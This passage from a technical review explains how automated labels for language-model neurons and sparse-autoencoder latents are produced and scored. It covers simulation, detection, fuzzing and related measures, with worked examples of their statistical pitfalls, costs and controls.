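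The problem may be milder for SAE latents. The BERT units were coordinates of the final layer's output, and we have less reason to expect a single meaning from these than from MLP neurons or latents. They also have some value on every sentence, while a latent is zero on most tokens, so most text can be ruled out as an example of what the latent represents. Paulo and colleagues found that labelling and scoring with the Pile instead of RedPajama-v2 changed the median detection score only from 0.74 to 0.76. But both corpora are broad mixtures, so this doesn't show that the labels would still be accurate on medical exams or computer code. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets, and an explainer's 40 examples could easily come from more than one.

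### Describing what a unit makes the model write

Some units are hard to describe by the text that activates them but easy to describe by their effect. One latent in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words related to reputation. The contexts that activate it have no simple description, and the label based on its activations has a detection score of only 0.6.

A quick way to find such effects is to multiply the latent's direction $d_i$ by the subject model's output matrix $W_U$, which converts the final residual stream into a score for each possible next token:

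$$\ell_i = W_U\,d_i$$

The largest entries of $\ell_i$ belong to the tokens that the latent promotes most directly. In an example from EleutherAI, a latent in a Pythia model was active on assorted function words and punctuation marks. The explainer could not find a pattern in them until it was given the top promoted tokens, which were "her", "she" and "herself". The calculation skips every layer between the latent and the output, so it is less informative for latents in early layers.

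Paulo and colleagues measure the effect in the running model instead. They take ten passages that end at the first token on which a latent is active, increase its activity there, and list the tokens whose probabilities rise most. An explainer then summarizes what the latent promotes. They argue that this will often be easier than describing inputs, because an exact description of the inputs has to reproduce everything the subject model computed up to that point. The method also provides causal evidence. Latents whose activity-based labels scored badly tended to have slightly better output-based labels.

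A complete description of a latent would often need to cover both what activates it and what it promotes. Liu and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active on words about cats and promotes words like "cute" and "lovely". They wrote separate input and output descriptions for latents in Gemma 2 2B, and where both were reliable, they differed in meaning in 70.7% of cases. A language model wrote and judged these descriptions, so the percentage is uncertain, but a single label clearly leaves out a lot.

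This method uses too many tokens to run on every unit. It takes about 758,000 tokens per latent, compared with about 1,000 for a label from EleutherAI's early pipeline. Using it to explain the 16.5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take about 12.5 trillion tokens.

Testing every unit is feasible if the test is a single question. The *Neuron Persona Library* tested each of a model's 442,368 neurons by pushing it up and then down and asking the model, "Who are you?" In 3.9% of the replies, the model identified itself as someone or something other than an AI. But a neuron that doesn't change this answer may still affect the code the model writes.

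### A trained explainer for every neuron

One way to cut the cost is to train a small explainer model. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, did this for the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released a description of every neuron in the model and the 8-billion-parameter explainer.

Choi and colleagues report that the descriptions score as well as a human expert's on automated metrics. The descriptions may still be inaccurate, because a human expert may also fail to find a good description for a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. Paulo and colleagues' results suggest that this is common. They labeled neurons in the base version of the same Llama model, and the labels got a median fuzzing score of about 0.55, even when they counted only the 32 most active neurons on each token. Labels for the latents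 of a residual-stream SAE got 0.81.

Better labelling tools might narrow this gap. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, claimed in October 2026 that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. His 2023 work at OpenAI had interpreted 1.7%. The two figures use different standards, a problem thezvi also warns about in *I Can See Everything* for similar figures on a newer model.

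### What the public collections hold

Unusually, OpenAI's 2023 dataset has both a label and a score for each neuron. Paulo and colleagues released their labels for several sets of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B dictionaries through Neuronpedia, the largest public collection of this kind.

In October 2026 Neuronpedia offered a search over 50 million latents and other vectors. These may not all have explanations, because visitors can also search by running their own text through a model, which doesn't require a label. On 9 November 2026 Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced 8.6 million neurons for nine models and 1.3 million community explanations. Even if each explanation described a different neuron, they would cover only 15% of the neurons.

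Stored scores are much rarer than labels. One typical latent, in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, has two labels on Neuronpedia but no score for either. One model generated the label "internet links or technical terms", and another generated "references to technical specifications and product details".

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for fuzzing results on Neuronpedia and found only one SAE that had them at scale, for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. In a Gemma 2 2B dictionary, 12 of the first 1,200 latents had fuzzing results. Readers can find a dictionary's label coverage by counting the labels in Neuronpedia's data, which can be downloaded in full for some SAEs. For scored coverage, they will usually have to run the scoring themselves.

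## Scoring by predicting activations token by token

One way to test a unit's label is to have someone who knows only the label predict how active the unit is on each token of a new passage. OpenAI automated this test in its 2023 work on GPT-2 XL (Bills et al.). The resulting measure is called the simulation score, and early SAE researchers used it to compare latents with neurons.

### Explaining and simulating

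According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), OpenAI ran GPT-2 XL over 50,000 passages and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. GPT-4 then read five top passages, with a number beside each token, and wrote a short explanation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that OpenAI produced those numbers by setting negative activations to 0 and scaling positive ones to whole numbers from 0 to 10. The scaling rounded down, so any activation below a tenth of the maximum appeared as 0.

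In the second step, GPT-4 acts as the simulator. It receives the explanation and some new passages, without the true activations, and predicts each token's activation as a number from 0 to 10. The third step compares these predictions with the true activations.

The simplest way to collect the predictions is to send one prompt per token, containing the explanation, the text up to that token and some worked examples from other neurons. Ten passages of 64 tokens would need 640 prompts per neuron, or about 197 million for all of GPT-2 XL. A more efficient method needs only one prompt per passage, which lists the tokens in order with the word "unknown" in place of each activation. A language model computes probabilities for the next token at every position of its input, so one can look up the probability GPT-4 gave each number at each "unknown" without having it write a reply.

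If $p_t(k)$ is the probability of the number $k$ at the slot for token $t$, the prediction is the average of the numbers weighted by probability:

$$\hat{a}_t = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{10} k\,p_t(k)}{\sum_{k=0}^{10} p_t(k)}$$

Suppose the simulator gives "unknown" a probability of 0.5, 0 a probability of 0.3, and 8 and 10 a probability of 0.1 each. The numbers have a total probability of 0.5, so the predicted activation is (0 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.1)/0.5 = 3.6.

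This requires access to the simulator's probabilities. When Cunningham and colleagues adapted the method for SAEs, OpenAI's public API returned them for GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4, so they had GPT-4 write the explanations and GPT-3.5 simulate the activations. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) also used a GPT-3.5 model as its simulator.

Scoring can also fail when the software returns only the most likely tokens, because none of them may be a number. Chen used Llama 3.1 8B as a simulator and asked for the 20 most likely tokens at each slot. In a trial of 100 passages, 21 failed because at least one slot had no number among its 20 tokens. Asking for 100 tokens reduced the failures to 88 in 11,590 passages. Anyone running an open model can avoid this problem by reading the probabilities of the eleven numbers directly, as Chen recommends.

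### The correlation

The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the predictions $\hat{a}_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Bars denote means, and the sums run over the tokens of all the passages together, rather than scoring each passage and averaging. A simulator can therefore raise its score by predicting which passages are active, even if it can't tell which tokens are. Chen found that a rule based only on which passages are the top ones can outscore GPT-4.

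Take five tokens with true activations 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and predictions 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. Both means are 2. The deviations from the mean are −2, −2, 6, −2, 0 for the truth and −2, −2, 8, −2, −2 for the predictions. Their products add up to 60, and their squares to 48 and 80, so

$$r = \frac{60}{\sqrt{48 \times 80}} \approx 0.97$$

The score is nearly perfect although the simulator missed one of the two active tokens. Other predictions for the same five tokens give very different results:

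| Predictions | What the simulator got wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 | missed the weaker activation | 0.97 |
| 1, 1, 4, 1, 1 | the same, on a different scale | 0.97 |
| 10, 0, 10, 0, 0 | also predicted activity on an inactive token | 0.53 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | found only the weaker activation | 0.00 |

So the score depends mostly on the strongest activations. A label that covers these and ignores everything weaker can score very well, but confidently predicting a strong activation where there is none, even once, lowers the score a lot.

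The second row is the first multiplied by 0.3, plus 1. Multiplying the predictions by a positive number scales the top and bottom of the formula equally, and adding a constant doesn't change the deviations. The simulator therefore has to get the relative sizes of the neuron's activations right, but not their actual sizes. In Chen's example, the true activations are 0, 1 and 2. If the predictions are the squares of these, 0, 1 and 4, the order is correct but the score falls to 0.96.

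OpenAI's method also calibrates the 0–10 predictions by fitting a straight line that converts them into the neuron's own units. For the first row of the table, the best line is $0.75\,\hat{a} + 0.5$, and the calibrated predictions are 0.5, 0.5, 8, 0.5 and 0.5. The correlation is still 0.97, and Chen notes that calibration never changes it when the line slopes upwards. A downward slope would turn a negative score into a positive one of the same size, so it's safer to compute the correlation before calibrating.

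### Putting the predictions into the model

Calibration matters for ablation scoring, which OpenAI treated as the gold standard. It replaces the neuron's true activations with the simulated ones while the subject model is running, and measures how much the model's predictions change. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula as

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[D\big(m(x,\,n = s(x)),\ m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[D\big(m(x,\,n = \mu),\ m(x)\big)\right]}$$

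Here $m(x)$ is the model's output on text $x$, $s(x)$ is the simulated activity of neuron $n$, and $\mu$ is the neuron's mean activation. $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A score of 1 means the simulated neuron works as well as the real one, and 0 means it is no better than a constant.

Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI mostly used the correlation, after finding that it was a reasonable substitute. The ablation score is a ratio, so it doesn't measure the size of a neuron's effect. If replacing a neuron with its mean changes the output by 0.001 and replacing it with the simulation changes it by 0.0001, the score is 0.9, even though the neuron barely affects the output. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* therefore overstates OpenAI's finding when it describes it as showing that the correlation is a proxy for a neuron's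 causal importance.

### Which passages to score on

The usual scoring set has five passages that strongly activate the unit and five random ones, 640 tokens in all. Random passages alone would be a fairer test of how the unit behaves on ordinary text, but they contain too little activity. With an L0 of 100, the average latent in a dictionary of 16,384 is active on about four of 640 tokens. In a dictionary of 262,144, the average falls to about 0.25 tokens, so most random samples contain no activity and their correlation is undefined.

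Using only the top passages would be worse. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), which applies simulation to image models, criticizes earlier work for checking descriptions only against the images that activate a neuron most, because these cover very little of its activity. The mixture is a compromise, and the scores depend heavily on how one samples it.

Including top passages can raise the score of a label that is too broad, such as "full stops" for a latent that activates only on full stops that close a quotation. Suppose each passage contains three full stops, the simulator predicts 10 on all of them, and the latent always activates with the same strength. If each of the five top passages has one full stop that closes a quotation and the random passages have none, the label scores 0.40. On ordinary text, where 20 in 1,000 full stops close a quotation, it would score 0.14.

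Cunningham and colleagues draw their random passages only from those in which the latent's activity varies, so even a latent that is usually inactive is active somewhere in each one. If each of the ten passages has one full stop that closes a quotation, the same bad label scores 0.57. Their method never tests whether a label wrongly predicts activity in passages where the latent stays at zero throughout, which is most passages for most latents.

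The scoring set may also affect which labels look best. According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), OpenAI got the highest scores by showing the explainer the five passages with the strongest activations, and adding weaker ones lowered the scores. But Paulo and colleagues found that examples from the whole range of strengths worked slightly better. Some of the disagreement may arise because they also tested on the whole range, whereas half of the usual scoring set consists of top passages.

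### The scores of GPT-2 XL's neurons

OpenAI found that the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* gives the average score over all 307,200 neurons as 0.15. Chen recomputed the scores of 400 neurons from GPT-4's stored predictions and got a mean of 0.160 and a median of 0.099. At a correlation of 0.1, the predictions account for only 1% of the variance in a neuron's activity, so for about half of the neurons the label is almost useless for predicting activity.

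OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* counts about 1,700, or roughly 0.6% of the neurons, and finds that even the explanations of these high-scoring neurons are far from faithful. Both counts can be correct, but they give different figures for scored coverage, so it would be safer to recount from the released data before quoting a percentage.

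OpenAI also says that most of the well-explained neurons aren't very interesting, and that GPT-4 failed to explain many interesting ones. To find neurons that depend on context, the researchers compared each neuron's activations with a lookup table of its average activation for each token, regardless of the surrounding text. They found neurons for similes, among others. They also noticed that GPT-4's explanations tended to be too broad.

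The explainer, the simulator or the neuron can each cause a low score, and the score doesn't show which one did. To check the explainer, OpenAI paid contractors to write explanations too. It concluded that GPT-4's explanations were worse than the contractors', while Cunningham and colleagues describe the same result as showing that GPT-4's were very close to average human quality. If the contractors' explanations are only a little better, an explainer that matched them wouldn't raise the scores much.

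The simulator affects the scores. Atkinson and Feucht report that simulators improved with size but hadn't reached human performance. Chen gave GPT-4's explanations of the 400 neurons to two other simulators, using the same passages. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text, averaged 0.197, and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.125. A threshold of 0.8 is therefore easier to reach with some simulators than with others. Chen also compared Jev and GPT-4 by rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the activations. Jev's advantage over GPT-4 disappeared on this measure, where Jev averaged 0.074 and GPT-4 averaged 0.083.

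In principle, an explainer and a simulator could score well using explanations that make no sense to people. OpenAI tested for this by asking people to judge the explanations, and the judges preferred the ones with higher scores.

### Raising the scores

OpenAI tried several ways to improve the explanations. In one, GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to its own explanation, then revised the explanation using the neuron's activations on them. This helps when an explanation is too broad. For instance, the explainer could test the mislabelled full-stop latent on an ordinary full stop and find that it doesn't activate. More capable explainers also raised the average score, though Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement as slow.

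Scores also depended on the subject model. OpenAI trained models with different activation functions, including a sparse one, and got higher scores. But scores fell sharply as the subject models got larger. OpenAI suggests this may be because later layers are harder to explain.

The largest gain came from explaining directions in activation space instead of individual neurons. OpenAI started with a random direction in a layer's activation space, had GPT-4 explain and simulate it, and then held the simulated activations fixed while adjusting the direction to increase its correlation with them. Repeating this produced directions in layer 10 with an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in that layer. Only about 1.5% of neurons scored above 0.718. Because the procedure optimizes the score, a high score is not independent evidence that the model uses these directions. But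 the result shows that GPT-4 could explain and simulate some directions in the layer well, so poor explanations and poor simulation can't be the only reason neurons score so badly.

This fits the first limitation OpenAI states, that a neuron may have no short description because it represents many concepts, or a concept humans have no word for. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* allows longer descriptions by treating a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts. A conventional explanation is the special case with one concept.

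The other limitations OpenAI lists would apply even if every neuron's explanation scored 1. The explanations leave out a neuron's effects on the rest of the model. They also describe a correlation without the mechanism that produces it, so they may fail on text unlike the test passages.

### From neurons to latents

Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to the residual stream of Pythia-70M, comparing SAE latents with other ways of choosing directions. They took 150 units of each type:

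- the coordinates of the stream
- random directions
- principal components, which capture as much of the variance as possible
- independent components, which are chosen to have activity as far from a normal distribution as possible

The latents scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers. By layer 4 they scored about the same as the independent components, and in the last layer they were hardly better than any of the alternatives. The coordinates did no better than random directions, as one would expect if nothing in the architecture distinguishes them from other directions.

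A higher average can still include many bad labels. The first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary average about 0.31, even though one of them scores −0.11. Their average is twice that of GPT-2 XL's neurons, but the two averages aren't really comparable because the subject model and the simulator are different.

When Cunningham and colleagues left out the top passages and scored on random passages only, all the scores were much lower, but the latents still scored higher than the other units, especially in the early layers. They think this version underestimates the latents, which are active on fewer tokens than the other units and so are more likely to be inactive throughout a small random sample.

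The small advantage in the later layers may be due as much to the method as to the latents. Cunningham and colleagues point out that late latents are often easiest to explain by their effect on the output, which the explainer doesn't see. GPT-4 also had trouble with patterns that involve the previous or next token instead of the current one.

The residual stream has no neurons, so latents can be compared directly with neurons only in the MLP layers. There, Cunningham and colleagues found many latents that were easier to explain than the neurons, but many others were dead. They skip any latent whose activity varies in fewer than 20 of 50,000 passages. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents might pass this test, leaving fewer scorable latents than there were neurons. The average score covers only the latents that pass, so a scored-coverage figure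 should count the skipped latents as unexplained.

Bricken and colleagues used the same explain-and-simulate approach on their one-layer transformer, replacing 512 neurons with more than 4,000 latents. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reports the conclusion that latents are better units of analysis than neurons. Paulo and colleagues note that Anthropic later used a similar method on latents from Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model.

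Cunningham and colleagues found about the same average score for dictionaries of different sizes, including some with fewer latents than the stream has dimensions. The small dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately, but this didn't lower their scores. A team that chose its dictionary by simulation score alone would have no reason to train a larger one.

Cost is a more practical problem. OpenAI called its procedure quite compute-intensive, even with one prompt per passage. Chen cites an estimate of $3,600 to simulate 100,000 latents with a 70B Llama model on 100 passages each, compared with $588 for detection. Simulating the 16.5 million latents in the wider all-layer dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B would cost about $595,000.

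## Scoring by telling active text from inactive text

Simulation takes so much compute because it predicts a number for every token, and for a sparse latent almost all of those numbers are zero. Paulo and colleagues instead treat a label as a classifier, which should let a scorer tell text that activates the latent from text that doesn't, even if the label doesn't describe how strong the activation is. They argue that this loses little, because a two-valued prediction (zero, or the latent's average strength when active) could capture most of the variance of a sparse latent.

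Even a perfect classifier of active and inactive text can miss much of the variance that simulation is meant to predict, because a latent's strength varies when it is active. If a latent is rarely active, and its strengths when active have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, a perfect two-valued prediction captures about $m^2/(m^2+s^2)$ of the variance. That is 80% if $s$ is half of $m$, but only 50% if they are equal, as in an exponential distribution.

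A label can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, so it has high recall (the scorer accepts most of the active passages) but low precision (many of the passages it accepts are inactive). The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, so it has high precision but low recall.

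### Detection and fuzzing

In detection, the scorer receives the label and five shuffled passages, and returns a list such as [1, 0, 0, 0, 1] marking the passages it predicts activate the latent. A passage counts as active if the latent's activation is above zero on any of its tokens. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) defines the detection score as the share of test passages that the scorer classifies correctly.

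Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 inactive passages and 100 active ones, which they drew equally from ten groups based on activation strength. EleutherAI's earlier version used 50 active passages and 20 inactive ones, so a scorer that accepted everything would have been right 71% of the time. EleutherAI therefore reported balanced accuracy, which averages the share of active passages accepted and the share of inactive passages rejected. That scorer would get 50% on this measure.

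Detection doesn't test which tokens activate the latent. If a latent is active only on the words "tight end", the label "text about American football" could get a perfect score as long as none of the inactive passages are about football.

Fuzzing tests the tokens by having the scorer read passages in which some tokens are marked and judge whether the marks are correct. In EleutherAI's version, each strength group supplies seven active passages, five with marks on the tokens that activate the latent and two with marks on randomly chosen inactive tokens.

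Fuzzing can give a high score to a label that names the right tokens but leaves out their context. Suppose the latent for full stops that close a quotation is labelled "full stops". The scorer would accept all the correct marks and reject nearly all the wrong ones, since a randomly chosen token is rarely a full stop. Detection would give this label a lower score. If 80% of the inactive passages contain an ordinary full stop, the scorer would accept those too, and its balanced accuracy would be at most 0.6.

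Paulo and colleagues found a similar case in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B, a latent labeled as verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scores 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer can easily recognize a marked "is" as a linking verb, but such verbs are so common that the label doesn't help it identify which whole passages activate the latent.

Fuzzing is also easier than simulation. Another latent in that layer has a label that describes web addresses with query parameters. The label scores 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. A simulator has to work out which parts of the address activate the latent, while the fuzzing scorer only has to distinguish marked addresses from other marked text.

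When EleutherAI checked some latents by hand, the scorer failed completely on the wrongly marked passages, perhaps because the task was too hard. Random marks may also look different from real ones, so a scorer could tell them apart without using the label.

### Surprisal and embedding scores

In surprisal scoring, the scorer doesn't answer a question. Paulo and colleagues use the base version of Llama 3.1 70B to compute the probability of a passage $x$ twice, once after the label $z$ and once after a generic description $z_0$, "Various unrelated sentences". The label's value for that passage is

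$$v(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid z_0)$$

A good label should have higher values on active passages than on inactive ones. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a random active passage has a higher value than a random inactive one. If three active passages have values of 12, 5 and 1, and three inactive ones have 3, 0 and −2, the active passage has the higher value in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the score is 0.89.

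Surprisal scoring adds up changes in probability over the whole passage. A label that gives the topic can make many words more likely, while a label for a punctuation mark affects only a few tokens. The score could therefore be high for a label with the right topic but the wrong token, and low for a correct punctuation label.

Embedding scoring treats the label as a search query. A model with 400 million parameters turns the label and each passage into vectors, and their cosine similarity replaces $v(x)$ in the AUROC. Using a model with 7 billion parameters instead didn't improve the scores much.

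Embedding scores measure similarity in meaning, which is a poor test for grammatical labels. One latent is active on the word "plus", and its label describes logical operators and conjunctions. The label scores 0.73 on simulation but only 0.43 on embedding, because a sentence that begins "Plus my potato bread" isn't about conjunctions. Another label, for words that connect clauses or indicate movement, scores 0.74 on embedding but 0.04 on simulation. It matches the general sense of the active passages, but the simulator predicts activity on the wrong tokens.

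### Cost and agreement with people

The table gives Paulo and colleagues' estimates of the cost of scoring 100,000 latents on 100 passages each, and the rank correlation of each score with human ratings. The simulation prices are for one prompt per passage.

| Score | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 | 0.69 |
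| Simulation | $3,600 | $31,500 | 0.60 |
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | – | – | 0.34 |
| Embedding | about $50, with an embedding model | – | 0.32 |

Simulation with a separate prompt for every token would cost $18,700 with Llama and $219,100 with Claude. Detection and fuzzing could cost less than the table shows, because about 70% of their input tokens could be cached.

A smaller scorer also saves money but lowers the scores. On the same labels, Llama 8B gave a median of 0.70 for both fuzzing and detection, while Llama 70B gave 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection. Claude gave 0.76 and 0.72, so paying for a stronger model made little difference. A threshold of 0.75 would be harder to reach with the 8B model, so the scorer should be named alongside any scored-coverage figure.

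For the human ratings, people read a label and a passage and chose one of four options, from the label being "not related" to the label describing the activation of the tokens. They rated 700 passages for 81 explanations, and each latent's rating is an average over at least five passages. With only 81 explanations, the 95% interval around the correlation for fuzzing runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.79, so it isn't clear that fuzzing agrees with people better than simulation or detection does. None of the options covers whether the label would also fit text that leaves the latent inactive, so agreement with these ratings is weak evidence that a score penalizes overly broad labels.

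Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score. Across 800 labels, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing but only 0.44 for detection. Surprisal and embedding correlated most strongly with each other (0.79). Fuzzing and detection together are a sensible minimum, since fuzzing tests the tokens and detection the passages.

### Rare latents and false alarms

A test set with equal numbers of active and inactive passages is very unlike ordinary text. Suppose a scorer accepts 80% of active passages and 5% of inactive ones. Its balanced accuracy is (0.80 + 0.95)/2 = 0.875, which looks good. But if one passage in 1,000 is active, then in a million passages the scorer accepts 800 of the 1,000 active ones and 49,950 of the 999,000 inactive ones, so only about 1.6% of the passages it accepts are active.

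In general, if a share $\pi$ of passages are active, and the scorer accepts a share $r$ of the active passages and a share $f$ of the inactive ones, its precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

In this example, the scorer must accept no more than one in 1,250 inactive passages for at least half of the passages it accepts to be active. A test with 100 inactive passages is too small to check this. Even if the scorer rejects all 100, its true acceptance rate for inactive passages could be as high as 3%, which would make its precision 2.6%.

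Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested how 18 measures respond to labels that are too broad. They took the correct label for a unit, extended it to randomly chosen inputs until it covered twice as many, and counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001. Balanced accuracy fell in only 54% of cases and AUROC in 59%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, fell in 99.8%, and ordinary correlation in 99.9%. But correlation on a mixture of top and random passages, the usual set for simulation, fell in only 60%.

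Most of the failures occur because units are rarely active. If a unit is active on one input in 1,000, broadening a perfect label to cover twice as many inputs lowers its precision from 1 to 0.5 but its balanced accuracy only from 1 to 0.9995.

Balanced accuracy can still help to find a roughly correct label. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each measure ranks correct labels above incorrect ones for units whose function is known, and balanced accuracy scored 0.80, close to F1's 0.81. But it can't distinguish a roughly correct label from one that is twice as broad. Anyone with detection results can give a better idea of a label's precision by reporting $r$ and $f$ separately, along with how often the latent is active in ordinary text.

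### Choosing the inactive passages

The score also depends on which inactive passages the scorer sees. Random ones are usually easy to reject because they have little in common with the active ones. In the "stop" example, suppose one inactive passage in 300 contains the word "stop". A random set of 100 inactive passages has a 72% chance of containing no "stop", in which case the broad label "the word 'stop'" would get a perfect detection score.

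Detection scores are hard to compare across dictionaries of different widths. Paulo and colleagues report a median detection score of 0.74 for Gemma 2 9B dictionaries with 131,000 latents and 0.70 for those with 16,000. Latents in the wider dictionaries tend to be rarer and more specific, so the text that activates them may be easier to tell apart from random text, even if their labels are no more precise.

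A harder test uses passages that leave the explained latent inactive but activate a similar one. EleutherAI tried choosing latents with similar decoder directions, but its method didn't fully account for passages that activate both latents.

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) instead chooses neighbours that are active on much of the same text as the latent being scored. It measures this overlap with Jaccard similarity, the amount of text on which both latents are active divided by the amount on which at least one is. A judge compares pairs of texts, one for the latent and one for its neighbour, and the score is the share of pairs in which the judge finds the label a better fit for the latent's own text.

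The two methods can choose different neighbours. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes two latents in a Pythia-160M dictionary, one active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". The cosine similarity between their decoder directions is 0.74, but their Jaccard similarity is 0.019. EleutherAI's method could pair these two latents, while the Jaccard method probably wouldn't.

A label can also fail a hard test because the dictionary contains several latents that do nearly the same thing. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* proposes a correction for shared labels that takes less computation: dividing a label's detection score by the number of latents it describes. In one set of annotations, "plural nouns" describes 101 latents, so a detection score of 0.90 would fall to 0.009. The adjusted score is a useful sign that the label doesn't identify a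 particular latent, but it no longer indicates how well the label predicts activity.

Scores on random inactive passages and on passages that activate only a similar latent measure different things, so it's best to report both. A combined score would depend on the proportion of each kind, and passages that activate a similar latent are much less common in ordinary text than in a hard test.

### Passages that activate a latent weakly

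Paulo and colleagues found that accuracy was lower on weakly activating passages for every way of choosing the explainer's examples. The drop was largest for labels written from only the strongest activations, though these labels were the best at rejecting inactive passages.

A low score on weak activations may be due to the latent as much as the label, especially in narrower dictionaries, where EleutherAI suggests that weak activations are less related to the latent's main meaning. Weak activations also account for little of a latent's total activity. If activation strengths follow an exponential distribution, the weaker half contributes only about 3% of the sum of squared strengths. Detection still gives weak and strong activations equal weight, so a label that covers everything important about a latent can get a mediocre score.

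*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* proposes a ranking test that keeps some information about activation strength. The judge reads the label and three passages, one each with low, medium and high activation, and ranks them by activation. Random guessing succeeds one time in six. In a test on 80 synthetic latents, this method scored the correct label above one that swapped high and medium activation for all 80, while yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22. The test strongly disadvantages yes-or-no scoring, because the swap doesn't change which passages are active.

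The paper also argues that yes-or-no scoring can't test a rare latent, because a random sample may contain no active passages. Paulo and colleagues avoid this by deliberately including active passages. But a latent that is active almost everywhere may still have no inactive passages to test.

### Scoring a whole dictionary

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of detection as one of eight measures of a dictionary's quality. For each selected latent, a language model writes a label from examples with a range of activation strengths. The same model then uses the label to predict which passages in a test set activate the latent. The test set mixes random passages with passages that activate the latent to different degrees, and the score is the accuracy of the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues note that automated interpretability scores often do not clearly separate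 different types of SAE.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* uses a test set of 14 passages per latent, which it says follows the SAEBench defaults. This may be enough for an average over many latents, but it isn't enough to judge individual labels. For one analysis, the paper keeps only labels that score above 0.7, which requires at least ten correct answers out of 14. A label would pass 9% of the time if the scorer tossed a coin for each passage. It would also pass if ten of the 14 passages were inactive and the scorer called every passage inactive. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that two other SAEBench measures should not be used and that the remaining ones are noisier than researchers had assumed.

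Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, use four active and four inactive passages of 128 tokens for each of 1,000 latents. The score for a latent is the harmonic mean of the share of active passages accepted, $r^+$, and the share of inactive passages rejected, $r^-$:

$$I = \frac{2\,r^+ r^-}{r^+ + r^-}$$

A scorer that accepts everything gets a harmonic mean of 0, compared with a balanced accuracy of 0.5, and one that tosses a coin averages about 0.43. A harmonic mean of 0.6 is therefore further above chance than the same score on an ordinary detection test. The harmonic mean still doesn't correct for how rare active passages are. The scorer that accepts 80% of active passages and 5% of inactive ones gets 0.87, almost the same as its balanced accuracy.

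Researchers can also score latents without writing labels. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), the evaluator reads several passages that activate a latent and one that activates only other latents, and must find the odd one out. Comparing this result with the latent's detection score could help show whether a low detection score comes from the latent or its label. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, also remove the language-model judge. They measure how a dictionary responds to pairs of contrasting stories, and report a rank correlation of over 70% with SAEBench results. Neither method can give a scored-coverage figure, because there are no labels to pass or fail.

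## Checking scores against controls and repeat runs

A detection score of 0.85 doesn't show why a label did well. The scorer may have inferred the answers from a pattern in the test items, without using the label. The latent might appear even in a dictionary trained on a model with random weights. The same label might also score 0.65 on a new sample of passages. Each possibility needs its own control, and the first requires only the test data.

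### Scoring without the explanation

Chen measured how well simple rules that don't use the explanation do on public scoring data. The largest set was Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing results for GPT-2 small, with 1,001 runs on 500 randomly chosen latents. A typical run has 20 active passages, with marks on tokens that activate the latent, and five inactive passages, with marks on arbitrary tokens. Neuronpedia cuts each active passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so that activation usually falls on the ninth token. A rule that answers "correct" whenever the ninth token is marked gets a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that scored the explanations.

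The 0.979 is uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks. Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version had produced them. If the marks on inactive passages fell at random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models on only slightly more than half the runs. A rule that only counts the marks avoids this problem and scores 0.969. Inactive passages have 3.6 marks on average and active ones have 1.9.

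Chen also derives the highest balanced accuracy (BA) that any rule reading only the marks can reach:

$$\mathrm{BA} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \mathrm{TV})$$

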